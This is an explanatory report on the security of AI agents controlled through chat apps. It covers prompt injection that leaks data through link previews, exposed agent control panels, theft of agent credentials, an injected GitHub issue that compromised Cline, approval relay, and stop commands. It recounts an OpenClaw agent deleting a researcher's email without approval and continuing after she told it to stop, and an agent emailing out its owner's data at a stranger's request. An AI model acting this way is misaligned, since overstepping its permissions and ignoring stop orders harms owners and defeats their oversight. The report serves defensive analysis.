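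PromptArmor ran a public test that let people check which combinations of agents and chat apps made unsafe link previews. The company reported that OpenClaw on Telegram was exposed by default. Its finding also covers Slack, Microsoft Teams and Discord, according to TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*. The test showed that the apps fetched the links, but a real attack succeeds only if the model also follows the planted instruction and puts the private data into the link's address.

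Software can prevent this leak without relying on the model. Willison (2024) reported security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that a program posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. The developers of a bridge can apply this setting once for all replies. Owners lose the pictures under links, which is a minor loss, but someone can still click the link and send the same data to the attacker.

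An agent can also leak private data without an attacker. OpenClaw has commands that show the model's reasoning or the details of its tool calls in the chat, which can help an owner work out why a task failed. This output may include web addresses and private data that the model read. If Maria turns it on in the residents' group and forgets to turn it off, her neighbours can see what the agent looked up. OpenClaw's developers recommend keeping it off in public rooms.

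### What laboratory rates mean at home

OpenClaw's documentation cites much lower success rates than Wang and colleagues found. Those lower rates come from a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks in 41 situations. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user, so an agent that leaked a file and mentioned this in its reply would have counted as safe.

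A low rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, ten attempts give about a 59% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. A model that resists one wording may resist many similar ones, and an attacker who learns from failures can do better than these figures suggest. OpenClaw's documentation cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences when people adapt their attacks.

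An attacker in a group chat, such as Tom, sees the agent's replies and can adjust his next message. Someone who emails Maria usually gets no response, so they learn very little from a failed attempt. A group chat with strangers is therefore a better place to practise an attack than a mailbox, even if the same model reads both.

OpenClaw's developers and Wang and colleagues also seem to disagree about whether more capable models are safer. The developers say that stronger models within the same family resisted attacks better, and they recommend the best available model for any agent with tools. Wang and colleagues warn that a more capable model may be better at carrying out a disguised attack. Their example compares GPT-5.4-Mini with Kimi K2.5, which differ in developer and training, so it can't isolate the effect of capability. The developers' advice has better support, but choosing a strong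 model doesn't make it safe to give the agent access to everything.

The laboratory figures mostly describe what happens after hostile text reaches the model. At home, an attacker first has to get the text to the agent, and the agent's tools and settings then have to permit the harmful action. The risk may be far below any of these rates for an owner who is the only person on the allowlist, never connects the inbox and has removed the shell. It may be higher if the agent can read every email and run any command, because the attacker can choose the moment and keep trying for months. None of the tests measured how often hostile text reaches a home agent, so an owner can't use their percentages to estimate how likely an attack is in a given year.

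## How exposed deployed systems are: internet scans and incident reports

Internet scans offer some evidence of how people set up their agents in practice. Between late January and early February 2026, security companies' counts of OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet ranged from 635 to more than 135,000, partly because the software was spreading quickly and partly because the companies counted different things. All the scans looked for the gateway's control panel, which is a separate way in from the chat account, so they can't detect attacks through chat. An exposed gateway still puts the owner's chats at risk, because it holds the credentials for them.

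### What the scans count

The control panel is a web page where the owner can talk to the agent and change its settings. It normally uses port 18789, a numbered entry point for network connections. Scanners look for exposed panels by trying that port on every public internet address or by searching an index of web pages for the panel's title. They can't detect a gateway that polls Telegram and keeps its panel private. Anyone who gets into the panel can command the agent directly, without being on the chat allowlist.

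Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* reports the smallest count, from the week when OpenClaw became famous. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* is based on a search for the panel's title and includes the exact query, so others can repeat it. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz, totals the distinct installations that appeared in daily scans of port 18789. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the result of the company's first 24 hours of scanning, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives its later total. Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* gives figures for the summer. All these companies sell security products or scanning services, so they benefit when the problem looks large.

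| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 26–28 January | Reachable control panels | 635 |
| Censys | 31 January | Pages with the panel's title | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January–8 February | Distinct installations over the whole period | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Installations in the first 24 hours | More than 40,000 |
| *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* | About 9 February | SecurityScorecard's running total | More than 135,000 |
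| Bitsight | 10 June | "Observations" | About 95,800 |
| Bitsight | 30 July | "Observations" | About 70,200 |

The last two totals are calculated from the percentages that Bitsight gives for each country.

SecurityScorecard has separate counts for installations and internet addresses. HEAL Security reports that the company found exposed panels in 82 countries, a figure that applies to the 42,900 addresses rather than the 135,000 installations. In an earlier count, 40,214 installations shared 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 installations per address. If the 135,000 and the 42,900 date from about the same time, the average had risen to about three. Some servers may run several agents, or the company may have counted some installations more than once.

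Exposure appears to have fallen by about a quarter in seven weeks, based on the summer figures. China accounts for almost three-fifths of the drop, while the number in the United States fell by only 9%. Owners may have closed their panels or stopped using OpenClaw, but Bitsight may also have changed how it detects the software. The July figure isn't directly comparable with Cruz's 30,000, because he used a special scan of one port and Bitsight's regular scanner covers hundreds. The regular scanner found almost 1,000 installations from January 1 to 27, just before Cruz's daily scans began to find many more.

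*OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, by fanweixiao, lists 605,904 installations, more than eight times Bitsight's July total. It also promotes a product for securing them. Relying on this number would be unwise without knowing how the list identifies an installation and when it removes old ones.

Nobody knows the total number of OpenClaw installations, so we can't calculate from these counts what share of owners are exposed. The counts also include servers with very little on them. Cruz notes that people can rent a server for five dollars to try the software, and Modat found that one of the panels belonged to a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers.

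### Why owners open the panel to the internet

During setup, OpenClaw users choose whether the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, from all networks, or through Tailscale, a private network service. According to Cruz, many people rent a cloud server and choose all networks because they want to reach the agent from anywhere. If the gateway polls for messages, they can control the agent by chat without this setting.

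The scanning companies disagree about how much OpenClaw's default settings are to blame. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard says the gateway listens on all networks by default, but Censys describes the default as local only. This may be partly because OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default, while an ordinary installation does not.

Attackers look for these panels too. Cruz quotes people who ran a honeypot on port 18789 and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, while the more sophisticated ones connected directly to the gateway and tried to bypass the login or run commands.

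### The claim that 63% had no authentication

A strong password makes an exposed panel much safer. *Here's why it's prudent for OpenClaw users to assume compromise* (2026) cites a claim by Blink that 63% of the 135,000 installations had no authentication, which would leave about 85,000 agents open to anyone who found them. Blink's post, quoted in the discussion thread *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, attributes the figure only to "a 2026 security researcher scan". RBC-Ukraine later repeated the figure from press reports.

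The figure may come from a misunderstanding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* also gives 63%, but as the share of installations found by SecurityScorecard that were "vulnerable". That is a different problem, because an owner can set a good password and still run outdated software. The matching percentage makes a mix-up plausible but doesn't prove it. SecurityScorecard itself puts the share with flaws that could let an attacker run code at 35.4%.

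Censys found that most of the panels it saw still required a token. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 63% without authentication, unless much changed after January.

Two accounts of searches that month also differ. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that a researcher found nearly a thousand installations, all without authentication. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, found hundreds of panels and checked some by hand. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes him as saying that eight of those he checked were completely open and the rest had "varying levels of protection". His result is more convincing because he tested logins individually, but he doesn't say how many.

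A login can also provide almost no protection. OpenClaw removed the option to run without a password or token when it took its present name at the end of January. But Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a" as a password or token, and that people were still installing older versions. He also saw owners put the panel behind a reverse proxy, which can bypass the login. The true share of open panels is unknown, and 63% is probably too high.

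### Chat credentials on an exposed gateway

O'Reilly's search shows how an exposed panel can give away the owner's chat accounts. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* describes what he did:

1. He searched Shodan, an index of devices connected to the internet, for the panel's title.
2. On open panels, he read the configuration file, which stored credentials as ordinary text. Across several installations he found Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials, keys for Anthropic's models and links for attaching a device to a Signal account.
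3. He sent the agent a request through the panel, and it showed him the file containing its standing instructions.

The Signal links are the most striking of these finds, because a linked device can read and send messages on the account. But the case record doesn't show that O'Reilly used a link or that the links still worked. A stranger could have done little with a link that had expired or still needed the owner's phone to complete the pairing. PromptRiskDB classifies the case as an exercise, meaning a researcher demonstrated the danger and no criminal is known to have exploited it.

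Someone who controls the panel can already command the agent, but the chat credentials also let them reach other people. O'Reilly wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) that an intruder could collect months of private messages from every connected platform and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. They could also hide messages from the owner or change the agent's replies. An owner who supervises the agent only by reading its replies on a phone might therefore see nothing wrong.

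A login on the panel doesn't protect credentials exposed elsewhere. Modat found web servers that let anyone browse their folders, several of which contained identity keys, registration secrets or pairing codes for Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. Closing the panel or the folder stops further copying, but stolen credentials keep working until the owner replaces them. The owner should also check the allowlist, because an intruder with access to the settings could have added their own chat ID.

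Access can also spread the other way, from the chat to the gateway. GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026), a July advisory, concerns a chat command that creates codes for pairing new devices with the gateway. People the owner had approved only to chat could use it without administrative rights. A colleague on the allowlist, for example, could have used it to connect directly to the gateway. Strangers couldn't, because the command worked only for approved senders.

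### A theft of agent files by malware

Malware on the owner's computer can take the same credentials even if the gateway is closed to the internet. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that sells security products, reported an infection by an infostealer, a type of malware that copies passwords and other valuable files. It took three kinds of OpenClaw files:

- The main configuration file contained the gateway's token.
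- A device file contained the private key with which the owner's device proves its identity to the gateway.
- Text files contained the agent's instructions and memory, which probably included notes on the owner's messages and appointments.

The malware found the OpenClaw files with a general routine that searches for certain file types and folder names, not one written for OpenClaw, so ordinary infostealers could already collect them. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write special modules for agents, as they have for Chrome and Telegram.

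The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) points out that a thief with the token could connect to the agent from elsewhere only if the gateway's port was open. The private key could help the thief pass as the owner's device. Hudson Rock doesn't list any chat credentials among the stolen data, although O'Reilly found bot tokens in the same configuration file on other installations. Hudson Rock's report confirms one theft from one computer but doesn't say that anyone used the stolen files against the victim, and the rest of it is about what could follow.

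### Use at work without approval

An employee who installs an agent on a work laptop may give a personal chat account control over company files. Sims reports in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* that researchers at Token, a security company, found a fifth of its clients were using OpenClaw, "possibly" without approval from their IT departments. The figure therefore doesn't measure unapproved use. Token's clients are not a random sample of companies, and a client may have been counted because of a single employee.

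Cruz matched internet addresses from scans to organisations and found installations in healthcare, finance, government and insurance. As of 30 July, Bitsight had assigned almost 95% of the installations in its industry table to technology companies, 16 installations to government and 11 to finance. Bitsight warns that hosting and telecoms firms are overrepresented because they own the addresses their customers use. An agent that a bank employee runs on a rented server would therefore count as technology, and one on an office laptop behind a firewall wouldn't appear.

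Some managers have banned OpenClaw. A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to *Here's why it's prudent for OpenClaw users to assume compromise*. But a ban doesn't help if employees don't know the software is on their computers. On 28 January, an attacker put an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, where an AI agent working for Cline, a programming assistant, read it. The attacker then used further flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Krebs on Security reports that thousands of systems received OpenClaw with full access and without their owners' consent.

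### Confirmed takeovers through chat

The infostealer infection and the attack on Cline affected real users, but neither involved an outsider taking over an agent by messaging it through its owner's chat channel. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) mentions "active exploitation" and system takeovers in several countries. The summary, which OECD labels as AI-generated, attributes these to misconfigured systems and software flaws, not messages from strangers.

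Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed OpenClaw installations to earlier breaches. Some of the same networks or servers may have been breached before, but the link doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw, let alone through a chat account.

The lack of confirmed cases may mean that such attacks are rare. A stranger has to find the bot, get past pairing or the allowlist, and persuade the model to do something harmful. Exposed panels are easier to find in large numbers. The honeypot's more capable visitors went straight to the gateway, and infostealers don't need to persuade a model either.

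Poor detection is just as plausible. A command from a hijacked chat account looks like one from the owner. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that malicious activity can appear normal when an agent acts with legitimate authority, which may delay its discovery. Most home users have no security team to examine the gateway's transcripts. Security companies that scan for open ports don't see the messages, and chat companies that can read them can't tell which ones the owner wrote.

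Victims may also choose not to report an attack. Private individuals generally have no duty to report that someone misused their agent. Companies often have to report breaches of personal data to a regulator, but the public may never learn whether the attack came through a chat.

Rarity could reasonably explain the absence of mass attacks by criminals, who have easier targets. It is a less convincing explanation for the absence of attacks by people the owner knows, such as a colleague on the allowlist or a partner who can unlock the phone. These people can already get the agent to accept their commands, which is the main obstacle for an attacker, and the owner may never suspect them.

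## Approving and stopping actions from a phone: product design and a reported failure

An approval prompt can prevent a harmful action whether the cause is a stranger's message, an instruction hidden in a file or the model's own mistake. But it works only if the owner reads the request carefully, and on a phone the owner sees less of what the agent is doing and is often busy with something else. Stopping an agent mid-task is even harder, because the chat may not deliver the word "stop" until the task is over. In February 2026, an AI safety researcher at Meta had to run to her computer because an OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email after she messaged it to stop.

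### How Claude Code relays a permission request

Some Claude Code bridges can forward permission requests to the owner's chat. Anthropic calls this permission relay and describes four steps:

1. Claude Code opens its usual dialog in the terminal, generates an ID of five random letters and passes the request to the bridge.
2. The bridge sends the request and the ID to the chat.
3. The owner replies "yes" or "no", followed by the ID.
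4. The bridge recognises the reply and passes the decision to Claude Code, which applies it only if the ID matches an open request.

The terminal dialog stays open throughout. Claude Code accepts whichever answer comes first and closes the other prompt. A "yes" covers only that one action.

The ID keeps a reply to one request from approving another. It never contains the letter "l", presumably because people confuse that letter with other characters, so there are 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, possible IDs. If an ID repeats within a session, Claude Code ignores any chat reply that uses it, and the owner has to answer at the terminal.

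The bridge treats a plain "yes" without the ID as an ordinary message to the model, not as approval, so the owner may think they have approved the action while the session is still waiting. A correctly formatted reply goes to Claude Code and never reaches the model, so approval doesn't depend on how the model interprets a vague answer.

Claude Code never relays the dialogs that ask whether to trust a project or whether to use a new MCP server, a program that gives the agent extra tools. Both decisions can affect everything the agent does afterwards, so it's sensible to require someone at the computer, even if an owner who is out has to wait.

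### One account that gives orders and approves them

In its user documentation, Anthropic warns that "anyone who can reply through the channel can approve or deny tool use". A colleague whom the owner has put on the allowlist can approve an action before the owner sees the request.

When the owner is the only person on the list, the same account gives the order and approves it, so an intruder who takes over that account can do both. Without permission relay, the approval prompt would appear only on a computer the intruder couldn't reach. The five-letter ID doesn't help, because it arrives in the same chat.

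OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* describes a somewhat different approval process. The approver sends the command `/approve` with the request's ID and chooses to allow the action once, allow it always or deny it. On Slack, Matrix and Microsoft Teams, requests can be approved by default in the chat where they originated. On Discord and Telegram, only designated approvers can approve them, and the person who gave the order doesn't have to be one. A mother could therefore let her son give the agent tasks but keep the approvals for herself. If she gives the orders too, the two roles are no longer separate, unless she sends approvals somewhere other than the chat.

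Before version 2026.2.2, a client with permission to write to the gateway but not to approve commands could still approve them by sending `/approve`. The chat command used an internal connection with higher privileges that bypassed the permission check, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026).

### What the approver sees on a small screen

Claude Code used to cut its preview of a requested action to 200 characters. Since version 2.1.211, the preview has included up to 3,500 characters of each part of the request. If a part is longer, the owner receives its beginning and end, with a note of how many characters are missing from the middle. Claude Code also neutralises invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text, which an attacker could use to disguise what a command does.

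To see why the old limit was dangerous, suppose that the owner asks the agent to copy this year's invoices to a backup drive and free up some space. The agent requests permission for this command, with the description "Back up 2026 invoices and free up space":

```
mkdir -p /Volumes/Backup/invoices/2026 && cp -R ~/Documents/Invoices/2026/. /Volumes/Backup/invoices/2026/ && diff -rq ~/Documents/Invoices/2026 /Volumes/Backup/invoices/2026 && ls -l /Volumes/Backup/invoices && rm -rf ~/Documents/Invoices
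```

The command creates a folder on the backup drive, copies the 2026 invoices into it, compares the two copies and lists the result. Then it deletes the entire invoices folder, including earlier years that it never copied. The deletion is in the last 27 characters, and a 200-character preview would have ended before it, showing the owner only what looked like a careful backup.

The current version relays the whole command, which is about 240 characters long. But the bridge's developer decides how the message is laid out, and could put the description first or leave out the command entirely. A notification on a locked phone has room for perhaps two lines. Even an owner who opens the chat and reads the whole command has to notice that the last path is missing "/2026".

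In a more serious version of this problem, OpenClaw's approval text could omit values from some commands that ran through a shell, so the computer could do something other than what the owner thought they had approved. OpenClaw (2026) fixed this in version 2026.2.24 by tying the approval text to the full command.

A longer preview also sends more of the owner's data to the chat platform. Claude Code now masks credentials it recognises, such as common kinds of API key, but not secrets without a recognisable prefix or private keys that span several lines. An approval request on Telegram could therefore leave one of these in the chat history.

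The phone and the terminal each show only part of what happened. Claude Code can list files and do other read-only work without asking, so an owner who gets a request on the phone to approve sending a document may not see what else the agent read first. The terminal shows the command but leaves out the text of chat replies, so someone at the computer can't see how the agent explained the command to the owner.

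### Why owners turn approvals off

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that, with default permissions, users can't start a large task and walk away. The agent may stop at its first file change, and the owner may come back hours later to find nothing done. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting turns off most permission prompts, which is particularly tempting for someone who is away from the computer and controlling the agent by chat. Outside a sandbox, OpenClaw's default settings have much the same effect.

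Permission relay lets the owner keep permission prompts on while away from the computer, but the owner still has to read them. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying attention after many prompts.

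A high approval rate doesn't prove much on its own, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

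These people may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Still, 13.6% is so low that even a much more careful group could miss most dangerous commands.

The figures are for Claude Code users in general and don't separate approvals by chat from approvals at a desk. Phone users may do worse if they are on a bus or in a meeting. But they may do better if they receive only a few requests a day, since the testers paid less attention as the prompts added up. Anthropic could find out by comparing the two groups.

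Many users no longer read every prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. In OpenClaw, choosing "allow always" in a chat can approve far more than the request on the phone's screen, because by default an entry on its list of permitted commands identifies the program but doesn't restrict what the program is told to do.

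Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It missed 17% of an earlier set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed action but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action it should block.

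In auto mode, the owner's phone receives far fewer requests, because a dialog opens only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This should help owners who would otherwise approve everything. It may not help much against an intruder in the owner's chat account, because the classifier judges an action partly by what the user asked for, and the intruder's requests would count as the user's. Anthropic has tried to limit this danger by designing the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

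### Sending a stop message to a busy agent

Denying a request stops one action. To stop a whole task, the owner's message has to get through while the agent is busy.

In Claude Code, messages from a chat wait in a queue until Claude's next turn, when Claude receives them together. A "stop" message waits like any other. The owner can refuse the next permission request, but a task that never needs permission may finish before Claude receives the message, which is a serious weakness if the task is destructive.

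OpenClaw handles stop messages with ordinary code, not the model. If a message consists only of a recognised phrase, such as "stop", "please stop" or "abort", the gateway ends the run. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists about twenty English phrases and mentions others in eight languages. The command `/stop` also clears waiting messages and stops any other agents that the first agent started.

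Anything else goes to the model as an ordinary message, including "Stop, I still need those", which contains more than the phrase. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, such a message is by default added to the conversation before the model's next step, but it doesn't interrupt a tool that is already running. If the tool is a script that deletes 5,000 emails, it may delete all of them before the model processes the message. Even then, the message works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it.

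An owner can choose a stricter setting, "interrupt", which ends the current run whenever a new message arrives. This is safer for an owner who might panic and type a whole sentence, but a harmless question such as "how is it going?" also ends the run.

Even a correct stop phrase may not stop everything. A program that the agent started in the background needs a separate command to end it, and OpenClaw's instructions are to ask the agent to do this, so the owner depends on the same model they are trying to stop. `/stop` also did nothing while the `/compact` command was shortening a long conversation, until a fix that the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) listed in June.

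### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described her experience with her OpenClaw agent on 23 February 2026. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

The agent began deleting email from her real inbox without asking. Willison (2026) reproduced her post and described her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

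Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended all its processes. When she asked about it later, the agent replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

The first of two failures was that the agent started without permission. Yue blames compaction, in which the software summarises a long conversation to make room for more text. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, but she wasn't certain it was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one.

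Her rule was also just a sentence in the conversation. If she had set OpenClaw to require approval for every command, the gateway would have enforced that requirement in code, and compaction couldn't have removed it, though she might still have approved a bad command.

The second failure was that Yue's messages didn't stop the agent. Her explanation doesn't cover this, but OpenClaw's code probably explains it. Until the developers changed the code a day or two later, the gateway's only stop commands were `/stop` and six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The word had to be the entire message, so none of Yue's messages would have qualified. The gateway would have passed them to the model or kept them until the run ended, depending on its settings.

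OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which are nearly identical to two of her messages. At first, the developers' tests required the gateway not to treat "do not do that" as a stop phrase, but version 2026.2.24 accepts it as one. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reported the release on 25 February, two days after her post.

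The timing and wording make it very likely that the developers were responding to Yue, but proving what happened on her computer would require its logs and the version she was running. If this explanation is right, the single word "stop" would probably have ended the run, and her more urgent messages failed because they were longer. People in a hurry can't be expected to remember which phrases work. "Wait", for example, was on the original list but isn't on the current one.

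The evidence for the incident is Yue's own account and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single press report, so it doesn't independently confirm her account. The figure of "hundreds" may be inaccurate because it comes from the agent's reply, which a language model generated. But Yue, who called the incident a "rookie mistake", had little to gain from inventing a story that embarrassed her.

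### When the connection fails

A lost connection blocks actions that need approval, but it also keeps a stop message from reaching an agent that is already working. If the owner's phone has no signal, a relayed approval request goes unanswered. Claude Code waits until someone replies. OpenClaw's requests expire after 30 minutes by default, and it treats this as a refusal. If no approval screen is reachable, OpenClaw refuses the command unless the owner has configured it differently, according to its *Exec approvals*.

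If a stop message doesn't arrive, though, the agent keeps working. In early 2026, a fault in OpenClaw's Discord connection could leave a bot offline for more than 30 minutes, according to the OpenClaw Newsletter. A release on 30 June included fixes for commands and queued messages that went missing or arrived twice on Telegram, WhatsApp, iMessage and four other platforms (OpenClaw, 2026).

The owner may not know when a message is lost. Claude Code doesn't confirm that Claude has processed a chat message, and it discards messages without an error if the session isn't set up to accept them from the chat bridge. A tick beside "stop" in the chat app shows at most that the message reached the platform or the bot. It is safer for the owner to assume the task is still running until the agent's activity stops.

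Restarting the computer may not end the task permanently either. Since September 2026, OpenClaw has been able to resume some interrupted tasks after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026). This is useful after a power cut, but after an emergency like Yue's, the owner should check that the old task hasn't started again.

### What the records keep

To find out afterwards what an agent did, and who approved it, an owner may need several records, because each leaves something out.

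| Record | What it keeps | Who can change or delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Orders, replies, approval requests and the answers to them; most tool details only if the owner turns them on | The owner, an intruder in the owner's account and the platform |
| Claude Code's terminal | Incoming messages, tool calls and a confirmation that each reply was sent, but not its text | Anyone at the computer |
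| OpenClaw's transcripts | The conversation in full, including the agent's turns | Anyone who can edit the owner's files, including an agent outside a sandbox |

In Claude Code, an approval sent by chat goes straight to the program, not the model, so the model's conversation record may show that an action went ahead but not who approved it. The chat history would show which account replied.

The agent's own explanation is the weakest record because the model produces it after the event. After the deletions, Yue's agent told her that it remembered her instruction and had written a new rule into its memory file, which may be true. Her screenshots are better evidence because they show the commands as they appeared. An owner who suspects serious damage should copy the transcripts to another device before restarting the agent.

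### The case for supervising by phone

Supervising an agent from a phone may still be better than the realistic alternative, which is often no supervision. If Yue's agent had shown its commands only on the Mac mini, she might not have noticed the deletions until she next sat down at it. The chat let her see the problem within minutes. It failed only when she tried to stop the agent, and the stopping mechanism is fairly easy to improve.

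Speed also helps with approvals, because an owner who can answer requests by phone while out has less reason to turn off all the prompts before leaving home. Permission relay keeps the terminal prompt open, so owners who prefer to answer at the desk still can.

Quick approval is most useful when the owner receives only the requests that matter. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who built a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to Slack for a person to review. He stopped using it when auto mode became available and now uses auto mode for all his coding, but he still personally reviews actions that affect other teams.

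No published study compares how quickly or how well people judge requests on a phone and at a desk. Researchers could repeat Anthropic's experiment with half of the testers answering by chat, and record how long each group took and how many dangerous commands it refused. Faster answers by phone would be an advantage only if phone users refused at least as many dangerous commands as desk users.

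## Limiting what a chat message can do

Owners tend to approve too much and can't always stop a task in time, so it helps to decide in advance what a message can start. Five restrictions can be placed between a message and a tool: a check on who sent it, a separate session, a limit on which tools that sender can use, a sandbox around the tools, and a confirmation on another screen. OpenClaw leaves most of these off by default because it is designed for one trusted user, and each restriction makes the agent slightly less useful to that person.

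### The sender and the room

A message in a group chat carries two IDs, one for the sender and one for the group. Anthropic tells developers of bridges to check the sender's ID. If a bridge checks only the group's ID, anyone in an allowlisted group can command the agent, and the owner may not control who joins. In a family WhatsApp group, for example, a cousin with admin rights could add her boyfriend, which would give him access to the owner's computer.

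OpenClaw's developers are more relaxed about this. They consider it normal to let every member of a private room trigger the agent if the owner trusts them all, and they reserve sender lists for rooms where strangers can join or post. This saves the owner from approving each member, but the owner has to reconsider whenever somebody joins, which few people are likely to do. Slash commands follow the platform's allowlist unless the owner lists who may use them. If that allowlist is empty or contains an asterisk, everyone there can use the commands.

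Checking the room as well is still useful, because it keeps an approved person from using the agent in the wrong conversation. OSV's *CVE-2026-41348* (2026) describes a flaw that let approved users get around this restriction in OpenClaw, because Discord slash commands skipped its list of permitted group conversations. The record gives the flaw a low severity score of 2.3 out of 10, and version 2026.3.31 fixed it.

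Matching on the sender's ID keeps out strangers, including those who copy the owner's display name. It does not protect against someone who has taken over an approved account, or against an instruction in a forwarded message. The inconvenience is small, since each person needs only one approval, and another if their ID changes.

### A separate session for each person

Setting OpenClaw's `dmScope` to `per-channel-peer` replaces the shared main session with a separate session for each person on each platform. Suppose Maria, who runs the agent, has also approved her teenage son, Leo, to message it. Separate sessions keep her conversation out of the agent's answers to him, and they keep an instruction planted in his chat from carrying over into hers.

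Under this setting, if Maria starts a task on WhatsApp and continues on Telegram, the gateway treats her as two people and doesn't carry the conversation over until she links the two accounts in its configuration. The setting covers only direct messages, so the members of a group still share one conversation.

As OpenClaw's developers point out, separate sessions don't give people separate rights. Nor do separate sessions stop an agent outside a sandbox from reading other sessions. If Leo has his own agent in a sandbox, that agent can by default look up only its own session and any it started, but Maria's agent could still read his conversations if an email to it contained a hidden instruction to do so. Another setting, `tools.sessions.visibility`, can limit each agent to its own sessions, or each session to itself. The developers recommend these settings but report no test of how well they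 protect people who share a gateway.

### Different tools for different senders

The `toolsBySender` list sets which tools the agent can use in response to each person's messages. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy*, the software looks for the most specific entry first: an ID on a particular platform, then an ID on any platform, a phone number, a username, a display name and finally an asterisk, which covers everyone else. The developers advise using IDs rather than changeable names when an entry grants extra tools.

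In *Agents of Chaos*, Jarvis would not have sent out its owner's email if a rule had denied non-owners both the email tool and the shell. The owner has to deny both because someone who can run shell commands can usually use them to read files and send email.

The rules are easy to get wrong in smaller ways. Denying `write` still leaves `apply_patch`, which can also change files. If Maria restricts Leo everywhere and then adds an empty entry for him under one agent, the empty entry replaces the restriction for that agent. But some limits don't depend on her settings. According to OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines*, non-owners who write to the agent by chat can never use the tools for scheduling jobs or administering the gateway.

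Mistakes have also turned up in the code that applies such rules. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden toolsBySender sender-key matching* tightened how the software matches senders to entries. OpenClaw's release notes list a related flaw in the setting for who may run commands outside the sandbox. The software compared the list of allowed people with the message's recipient as well as its sender. If the gateway is linked to the owner's personal number, the owner is the recipient of an incoming message, so this check could let an unauthorized sender through.

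Even a correct rule depends only on who started the current turn, so it doesn't help when Maria asks for a summary that includes her neighbour Tom's messages. OpenClaw suggests giving untrusted text to a second agent that has no tools, or can only read, and passing its summary to the main agent. An attacker then has to get an instruction through the summary, which is harder but not impossible. This requires another model call for each document and may lose details that Maria needed. She also has to restrict which agents can write to each other, because by default they all can.

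### A sandbox or a separate machine

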